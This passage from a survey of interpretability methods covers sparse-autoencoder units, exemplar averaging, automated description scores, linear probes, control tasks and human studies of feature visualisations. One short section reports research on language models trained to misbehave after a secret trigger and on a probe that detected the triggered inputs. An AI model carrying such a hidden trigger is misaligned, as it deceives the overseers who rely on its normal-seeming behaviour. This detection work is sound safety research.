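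However, the units tested were not typical. Tian and colleagues left out units that were rarely active or that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. This removed 79% of the units in the largest autoencoders. The share of insensitive units among the excluded units is unknown.

Average unit sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few units at a time, so a unit for mathematics may not activate on algebra if another unit covers it. In an autoencoder trained on the small network, a fur unit might likewise fail to activate on poodles because another unit responds to them. Its exemplars would all show fur, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the unit misses poodles.

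### Averaging the crops

Averaging image patches is a simple way to check whether a set of exemplars is consistent. VEBI, one of the methods that Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas survey, averages the image regions where a unit is highly active.

Suppose a researcher averages 100 crops from channel 12. If the channel responds to front-facing faces, the eyes and nose fall in roughly the same places in each crop, so the average shows dark spots in a recognisable arrangement. Details in unrelated positions fade. If they vary independently from crop to crop, averaging $n$ crops reduces their contrast to $1/\sqrt n$ of its original value, or a tenth for 100 crops.

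Averaging the crops can reveal a shared shape but not a shared texture. Hair runs in a different direction in every crop, so the average of 100 patches of fur is a smooth brown square, even if the channel responds only to fur. A sharp average is good evidence that the crops share an arrangement of shapes or colours, but a blurred one could mean that they share a texture, show the same shape at different angles, or have nothing in common.

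Averaging can also merge separate groups. Olah and colleagues found a polysemantic unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and averaging its images would mix the two. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) instead sorts a unit's images into groups and averages 15 images from each group separately. For class units, the groups showed different views of one class, such as a restaurant. Units in the hidden fully connected layers tended to respond to a variety of concepts, so a single average would have been misleading for many of them.

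### From exemplars to a written description

A large model has far too many units for people to inspect, so researchers now have language models read the exemplars. Bills and colleagues introduced the best-known procedure in 2023. As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, GPT-4 sees the five text excerpts that activate a unit most and writes a short description of what they have in common. GPT-4 then reads between five and ten new excerpts and uses only the description to predict the unit's activation on each word. If $a_i$ are the real activations and $s_i$ the predicted ones, the description's score is their correlation:

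$$\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sigma_a\sigma_s}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ are standard deviations. A perfect description scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use two tests that need less, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the excerpts that activate the unit. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the unit.

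Oikarinen and Weng adapted the original test to images. In place of GPT-4, they used SigLIP to estimate how likely it is that a photograph contains the described content. They also proposed descriptions that cover the whole activation range, in the form of weighted sums such as

$$s(x)=w_1P(\text{dog}\mid x)+w_2P(\text{pet}\mid x)$$

where each $P$ is the estimated probability that photograph $x$ contains the concept. They fitted the weights to activations on a training set and scored the descriptions on separate photographs. The table gives average correlations for units in the second-to-last layer of two classifiers, one trained on objects and one on places.

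| Source of the description | ResNet-50 (objects) | ResNet-18 (places) |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN, from the top 15 images | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network Dissection, from the top 0.5% of activations | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect, from the top 100 images | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Weighted sum, using dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, using SigLIP's estimates | 0.38 | 0.44 |

A description with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation, and one with 0.09 for less than 1%. The weighted sums have an advantage because they can contain up to ten concepts. The method in the last row might also benefit because the researchers used versions of SigLIP both to write and to test its descriptions, but it still led when they tested with a model from another family.

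A harder test replaces the unit's real activations with those predicted from its description and measures how much the network's loss changes. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the unit's average activation. For ResNet-50, the best method scored 0.07 and the older ones about 0.02 or less, so even the best descriptions can't replace the unit.

### Can a score detect a wrong description?

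Researchers have used many scores to evaluate descriptions of units, and some give high values to descriptions that are plainly wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of active photographs that fit it | Share of fitting photographs that are active | Intersection over union |
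|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal", although "animal" is too general. The second gives full marks to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only the last score ranks the right answer, "pet", above the other three.

Researchers often check a description by showing people a unit's exemplars and asking whether the description fits. This measures only the first score, because people see nothing outside the exemplars. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels in a similar way, so the participants could have accepted labels that were too general.

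Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on units from vision and language models. They started with the best available description of each unit and the list of items it fits. In one test they removed half of those items at random, to mimic a description that is too specific. In the other they doubled the list by adding random items, to mimic one that is too general. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also in simulations with ideal units.

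Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 score and AUPRC. The share of exemplars that fit the description never fell in the second test. The researchers stress that passing is a minimum requirement. Randomly altered lists are an artificial kind of error, but the researchers found nearly identical results with real broader categories, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs.

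How researchers choose the test items matters as much as the formula. To save money, Bills and colleagues and some later researchers took half of the items from the top of the unit's ranking and half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units when the description became too general, compared with 99.9% when all items were random. This is probably because most concepts are rare. Suppose a description fits 0.1% of photographs, and a broader one fits those plus another 0.1% that don't activate the unit. A random sample of 25 photographs has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the extra ones, so the two descriptions nearly always get the same score.

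Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct description they already knew, such as class units. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is guessing. Correlation reached 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the kind that uses fewer resources.

Generating new items to fit a description has the opposite bias. If a language model writes ten texts about dogs and the pet unit responds to all of them, "dog" looks like a perfect description. Tian and colleagues don't use written descriptions, but their sensitivity score has a similar limit. It doesn't measure whether other content also activates the unit, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

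### High scores without learning

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote descriptions of the autoencoders' units and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while in smaller models the trained version had a clearer lead. Scores were close to chance in a control that randomly changed each word's starting representation every time the word appeared, so fuzzing can detect some failures.

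The units in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words. A description like "activates on the word 'river'" can be correct for such a unit, and it then deserves a high score. Such units can appear without training, because even an untrained network produces similar activations for similar inputs. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which the scores didn't reflect.

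In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the directions from which the autoencoder rebuilds the representation at random values. In another, they let these directions move only slightly from their random starting values. In a third, they fixed the directions that determine when each unit activates, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the rebuilding. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

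The third version is close to what Szegedy and colleagues did by eye in 2013, because each of its units is a random direction with a learned threshold. The first two versions are less surprising, because training could still determine when each unit activates, and exemplars and descriptions depend only on that.

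## What does a probe's accuracy show?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the small network's third layer distinguishes dogs lying down from dogs standing. If no single channel responds to posture, the channels' exemplars won't show whether it does. The researcher can test this directly by labeling a few thousand photographs by posture and training a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the labels from the layer's activations.

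### Training a linear probe

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher runs it once on every photograph and stores the representation $h$, here the 64 channel averages, next to the label. The probe then computes

$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and softmax turns the scores $Wh+b$ into probabilities that add up to 1. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, one of the two losses that Gairola and colleagues compared for their effect on heatmaps. Minimising it is a convex problem for a linear probe, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher then measures accuracy on photographs held back from training.

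Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. Probes are fast to train once the activations are on disk. For ResNet-50, they could run about 100 photographs per second through the network but train probes on about 6,000 stored representations per second.

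### Why later layers score higher

Alain and Bengio trained a probe on the output of each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belonged to. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

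The error fell at almost every step. Later probes also had more inputs, because the researchers averaged each channel over its positions and later blocks have more channels. But this can't explain the whole trend, since the error fell by 26 points across six blocks with the same number of channels.

The trend can arise because a layer can change the form of the information about the photograph, although it can't add any, since it computes its activations from the previous layer's. In the earlier example, no linear probe could detect whether exactly one of two channels $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, was on. Now suppose the next layer passes both on and adds a channel $c=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 1 only when both are on. The weighted sum $a+b-2c$ is then 1 if exactly one channel is on and 0 otherwise. A linear probe on the second layer would therefore be perfect, although the first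 layer determines everything in the second.

An image classifier computes its answer with a linear classifier on its last representation, so training pushes the classes to be linearly separable there. Each layer can separate the classes only a little, which makes a gradual rise in probe accuracy plausible. But training doesn't require this, and a network could in principle scramble the classes in the middle layers and separate them at the end. Alain and Bengio call the separability of the middle layers a by-product, and think its regularity needs further study.

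The rise applies to the classes the network was trained to predict. Other properties can become harder to read in later layers. For example, the small network's third layer might lose the exact position of a dog's eyes, because the network can compute the class scores without it.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a defect. They built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then trained, but probes found no useful signal in the skipped layers. The falling loss alone would not have shown that half the layers were unused.

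### Base rates, capacity and data

A probe's accuracy depends on the representation, but also on how common each label is, how flexible the probe is and how many examples it trains on.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test photographs were taken outdoors. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "outdoors" is right 90% of the time. A second probe correctly labels 95% of the outdoor photographs and 65% of the indoor ones, so it gets 855 + 65 = 920 right. Its accuracy is only two points higher, although it has learned to distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs. Averaging each probe's accuracy on the two labels shows the difference more clearly, giving 50% for the first probe and 80% for the second.

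Many researchers instead report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 no matter how common each label is. Researchers can also weight errors on the rare label more heavily during training. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that this worked better than sampling the rare examples more often.

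Base rates in published work can be nearly as uneven as in the invented example. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained probes on GPT-2 to decide whether two expressions in a sentence refer to the same thing. The linear probe was right 81.2% of the time, about three points better than always giving the more common answer, which was right 78.3% of the time.

A probe with more weights can memorise the labels of more photographs. A yes-or-no probe on 64 averages has 65 adjustable weights, so it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 65 photographs. On the full list of 4,096 activations, it could do the same for 4,097 photographs. Held-out photographs reveal this memorisation if their labels are unrelated to the memorised ones. They help less when the same breeds or words appear in both the training and held-out sets.

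### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for a kind of memorisation that carries over to new examples. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model that represents each word differently depending on its sentence. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a set of 45 tags.

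For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might become a verb, and it would then count as a verb in every sentence. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in training, so a probe can score well on new sentences by recognising each word and recalling its tag. It can't do so by detecting parts of speech, because the random tags are unrelated to them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

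$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The multilayer probe in the table has one hidden layer between the representation and the answer. By default this layer has 1,000 units.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

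The large multilayer probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could also learn an arbitrary tag for most words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which was the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity. It randomly disables parts of the probe during training.

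The probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a proper noun and a plural ending separately and combined them itself. If so, the representation may not contain that combination.

The multilayer probe was 92.3% accurate at predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, and the simplest probe was 89.0% accurate. Some information about sentence structure may therefore be present in a form that the simplest probe can't use.

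### Does the control measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because the random tags are unrelated to anything in the representation. Li and colleagues tested this by repeating the control on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the probe alone had learned the task, its accuracy on random tags should have stayed about the same.

Another method, called probing via prompting, uses no separate classifier. It adds a series of trainable vectors before the text, and GPT-2 itself predicts the tag.

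| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the random tags was lower for every method with an untrained GPT-2 than with the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well. A probe has to identify a word before it can predict the word's random tag, and the trained model's representations evidently make this easier.

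The same thing would happen with a control for the posture probe if a researcher assigned each breed at random to "lying" or "standing". A probe could easily learn these labels from a layer that separates breeds well, so selectivity would fall even if the layer also represented posture clearly. Low selectivity can therefore result from a rich representation as well as from an overly flexible probe.

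The two ways of judging a method also gave conflicting results. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but it learned the least from the random one, where it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns little on its own. Their result doesn't fully establish this, because the trainable vectors act through GPT-2's own layers. They acknowledge that a random network's noise may prevent those vectors from working. If so, prompting could still learn a good deal on its own in a trained network.

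Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on one representation, which was Hewitt and Liang's main use of it. When the representation changes, a difference in selectivity needs a further explanation, and they offer one for ELMo's two main layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

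### Untrained networks as a baseline

For comparison, researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The probe's error was 8% on the images themselves and 2% on the untrained network's features. Accuracy of 98% on the trained network would therefore be poor evidence that training had produced the features the probe used.

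How high this baseline is depends on which parts of the network are random. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo, while Li and colleagues' reached only 38.8% on an untrained GPT-2. The tasks were similar, though the probes and data differed. Much of the gap probably arises because Hewitt and Liang randomised only the part of ELMo that combines words in context and kept its trained word representations. Most words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so those representations already give a probe much of the information it needs. Comparison with the ELMo baseline therefore shows what training adds to the processing of context, whereas comparison with the GPT-2 baseline shows what training adds overall.

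Subtracting the baseline can also hide a real difference. A probe on ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate at identifying parts of speech than one on the untrained version. But its selectivity was 10.8 points higher, so it probably relied much less on recognising individual words.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe learns a property as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine a sender who knows all the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations. Both can use a probe to shorten the message. Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gives a probability of 1/8.

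The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the labels go out in blocks. The first block uses a code that treats all $K$ labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

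where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In the experiments, the first block had 0.1% of the data and most later blocks doubled the total. A probe that learns the property from a few examples makes all the later blocks cheap, while one that needs half the dataset pays for its early mistakes.

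Voita and Titov used a large probe with two hidden layers on ELMo, with the tags from Hewitt and Liang. The lengths are in thousands of bits. A code without a probe would need about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

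In layer 1, the accuracies are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. The probe can learn them, but it needs far more data.

The difference between the two measures is clearest at layer 0, which represents each word without its context. A probe there can learn one random tag per word almost perfectly but can't tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, so selectivity is negative (−2.6). The real tags still take fewer bits to encode, because words with the same part of speech share patterns that a probe can learn early, whereas it has to learn each random tag separately.

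A second version of the method sends the probe's weights as part of the message and counts their bits in the description length. It gave the same ranking, and Voita and Titov found description length more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe. The objection about control tasks still applies. Encoding the random tags with the same kind of probe took 302,000 bits in layer 0 and 717,000 in layer 2, so description length also depends on the representation.

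### The strongest possible probe

Everything so far favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information. This is the uncertainty about $T$ that knowing $R$ removes. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

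$$I(T;R)\ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average cross-entropy. A better probe lowers the cross-entropy and brings the bound closer to the true value, so deliberately using a weak probe gives a worse estimate. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe might have "just learned the task" makes no sense, because a probe can learn the task only if the information is there.

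The argument is correct for mutual information, but it has a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues themselves call stunning. If different sentences always have different representations, the representations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something close to this assumption for standard language models. The strongest possible probe would therefore give the same result for any layer that keeps sentences distinct, even in a random network. It would measure how well the text determines the property, and nothing about the network.

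Pimentel and colleagues accept this and question whether such probing is well founded. They propose comparing the representation with a simplified version, such as one that keeps only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part of speech is not a very informative property to probe for, because the word alone usually determines it.

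They also call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers one by measuring what a learner with limited data can gain. Processing can increase the information available to such a learner. For example, a hidden layer that turns "exactly one of two channels is on" into a weighted sum would help the learner learn from fewer examples, even though ordinary mutual information stays the same.

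The two sides are largely measuring different things. A photograph's pixels determine the dog's posture as well as any layer does, so asking whether a layer retains that information is uninteresting. A linear probe's score is informative because the probe is weak, so its success depends on computation the network has already done. Description length is a compromise that allows stronger probes but penalizes them for the data or weights they need.

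### What a low score rules out

If a linear probe is trained well on plenty of correctly labelled data and still does no better than the base rate, the property is not linearly readable from that layer's representation, at least for photographs like those in the dataset. The layer may still contain the information in another form, as the two-channel example shows. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

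The researcher may also have probed the wrong list of numbers. A probe on the 64 averages would probably fail to locate the dog's eyes, while one on all 4,096 activations might succeed. In a language model, researchers often probe only the activations at the last token, but the information may be at an earlier one.

Incorrect labels also lower a probe's accuracy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had three language models classify 1,000 sentences from a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%. A probe that recognised grammatical sentences perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some sentences.

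### Cues that come with the label

Suppose the posture probe reaches 95% accuracy on held-out photographs with equal numbers of lying and standing dogs. Dogs often lie on carpets and stand on lawns, so the probe may be detecting the surface under the dog instead of its posture. Held-out photographs from the same collection don't reveal this, because the surface predicts posture in them too. The researcher needs to test the probe on photographs of dogs lying on grass and standing on carpet.

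Neither selectivity nor an untrained baseline is designed to detect the problem. If a network has learned to recognise grass, a probe will do better on it than on its untrained copy. The control task used to measure selectivity gives each breed a random label, which is unrelated to the floor in the picture.

Kantamneni and colleagues found such a cue in a dataset for telling human text from ChatGPT text. One unit of a sparse autoencoder separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers were probing the last token, and the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A probe's high score on this dataset could therefore have little to do with writing style.

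They also tested a single autoencoder unit that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64. The unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it detected particular English words rather than the idea of a living room.

The difficulty is greatest when the label depends on how researchers collected the items. In the preprint *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) considers probes meant to detect whether a language model has seen a set of test questions in training. The researcher trains a probe to separate suspect questions from ones the model can't have seen. The unseen questions are often newer, so they also differ in topic and style. Braun cites work in which a classifier with no access to the model separated such sets well.

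In one earlier study that Braun discusses, a probe separated seen from unseen texts with an AUC of 0.698 when the texts were split by date. When the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, the AUC was 0.540 for items the model had seen once and 0.519 for items it had seen twice. The comparison is only suggestive because the models also differed, but a real memory signal would be unlikely to weaken with repetition.

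Comparing layers doesn't solve this problem. Braun tested how well probes on Pythia language models could detect surface differences between sets of text. When the sets differed by date, accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points across layers. An increase in accuracy with depth, like the one Alain and Bengio found for image classes, can therefore come from an irrelevant difference that is easier to detect in later layers. Correcting for such differences is also hard. Braun's one apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the correction.

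### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A probe on raw activations gives weight to every unit, including polysemantic ones. If a sparse autoencoder separates those units into cleaner directions, a probe might need only a few of them and be less likely to pick up irrelevant cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each autoencoder unit $i$, they computed the difference between its average activation on the positive examples $T_1$ and the negative ones $T_0$:

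$$\left|\frac1{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1}z_{j,i}-\frac1{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0}z_{j,i}\right|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 units with the largest differences and trained a linear probe on those. To compare methods fairly, they imagined a researcher who tries several and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then measured whether adding the autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on test data.

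Adding autoencoder probes to the options didn't improve average performance. With up to 1,024 training examples, a researcher who used validation data to choose between probes would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful advantage with very few examples or unequal classes. A direct comparison showed no meaningful advantage when some labels were wrong, a case where validation data can't guide the choice. On eight datasets where the test items differed in kind from the training items, autoencoder probes often did worse than probes on raw activations.

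An earlier study of one dataset had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, using each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes did better on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% of the full collection when probes used only the last token. Much of this apparent advantage came from a weak comparison, since the figure fell to 8.7% when they also let the raw probes learn which tokens to use.

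These results don't show that autoencoders discard the information. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes probes that sorted photographs into 100 classes using three vision models. For BLIP, all the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, whether they used the raw features or the autoencoders' units. For DINOv3, 18 of 19 probes did. The scores for CLIP were lower.

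A property can be linearly readable without having a unit of its own. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a physics model predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single autoencoder unit passed the researchers' tests for that property. The probe had an advantage because it could combine information from the whole representation. It was also trained to predict a label that the researchers supplied, whereas the autoencoder learned its units without labels.

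### Properties nobody labelled

A probe can test a layer for 113 properties without anyone looking at a picture, whereas synthetic images, heatmaps and exemplars usually need a person or a language model to look at them for every unit. The probe's result doesn't depend on someone noticing the right detail in nine photographs, and it is a number that researchers can compare across layers.

This makes probes practical for monitoring a model in use. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models trained to misbehave after a secret trigger. A direction computed from a few generic questions and answers, without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, detected the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that triggered and ordinary inputs differed so much that many directions would have separated them.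 The direction's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of misbehaviour.

But the researcher has to name the property first. If nobody thinks to label the floor, the posture probe's 95% accuracy gives no hint that the floor matters. Exemplars can give that hint, because a researcher looking at a row of dogs on carpets may notice the carpets.

Researchers can find exemplars for a yes-or-no probe as well as measure its accuracy, because the probe's weights define a direction and exemplars are the inputs that score highest along a direction. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

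## Which outputs help people predict what a unit responds to?

A computer can calculate a probe's accuracy, but a synthetic image, a heatmap or a row of exemplars is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Researchers can check this by showing people these pictures and asking them to predict how the unit responds to an image they haven't seen. If channel 12 responds to fur but someone concludes from its exemplars that it responds to eyes, they would wrongly predict a high activation for a hairless dog and a low one for a sheepskin rug.

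### A choice between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiment of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They used the 2017 recipe to make synthetic images for channels in Inception V1. In each forced-choice trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activates a channel strongly and one that activates it very little, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

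Participants learned about the channel from 18 reference images shown on either side of the two photographs. Nine activated the channel strongly, and the other nine produced very low activation. The reference images were all photographs in one condition and all synthetic in another. Nine of the synthetic images were optimised to raise the channel's activation and nine to lower it. After every answer, participants found out whether they were right.

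Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Their accuracy was close to 50% without reference images. Participants were more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

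A second experiment tested 23 people, 13 of them non-experts, on 80 channels and varied the number of references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online, with 130 people for each kind of reference, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
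|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One high | 64% (65% in the abstract) | 73% |
| Online, 260 people | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

Novices did about as well as experts. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were slightly easier to predict than random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the attractive examples in publications are fairly typical.

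Photographs weren't better for every channel. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with photographs and nine with synthetic images. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to be sure, but a researcher who has time may learn something by using both kinds of image.

### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose correctly between two unrelated photographs without knowing which part of either one affects a channel's activation. The main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2021 tested that knowledge more directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel and covered part of each with a plain square 40% as wide as the photograph. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

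If channel 12 responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible. Synthetic images should help participants do this if they isolate what excites a unit.

The researchers tested 18 channels of Inception V1 online, with 50 people for each of five kinds of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
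| Nine exemplars, five exemplars with four synthetic images, or nine exemplars blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but synthetic images were not significantly better than the alternatives. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, while its results give 67%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the margin is four points either way, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

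Participants also did only slightly better with references than without them. Without any information about the channel, a participant would be right about 63% of the time by always choosing either the copy that shows more of the main object or the copy whose covered area has less contrast. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the paper's two first authors took the test and scored only one to six points higher.

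Accuracy also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. Participants did well on a few channels, scored close to chance on most, and scored clearly below 50% on one. They tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so part of the difficulty came from the photographs and not from the references.

These experiments came closest to testing a marked region separately with the blurred exemplars, in which only the most important patch stayed sharp. This should have shown participants where to look, but it produced no measurable gain. However, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that adding the most strongly activating patch and the class to an exemplar makes units in vision transformers significantly easier to interpret. The class name may account for some of this, since blurring doesn't provide it.

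### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

The first two studies used a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for 767 units from nine networks. About 30 people judged each unit with each kind of reference, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

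With exemplars, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict, and no network had more predictable units than GoogLeNet, the oldest one. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. For the other seven networks, people predicted more accurately with exemplars than with synthetic images.

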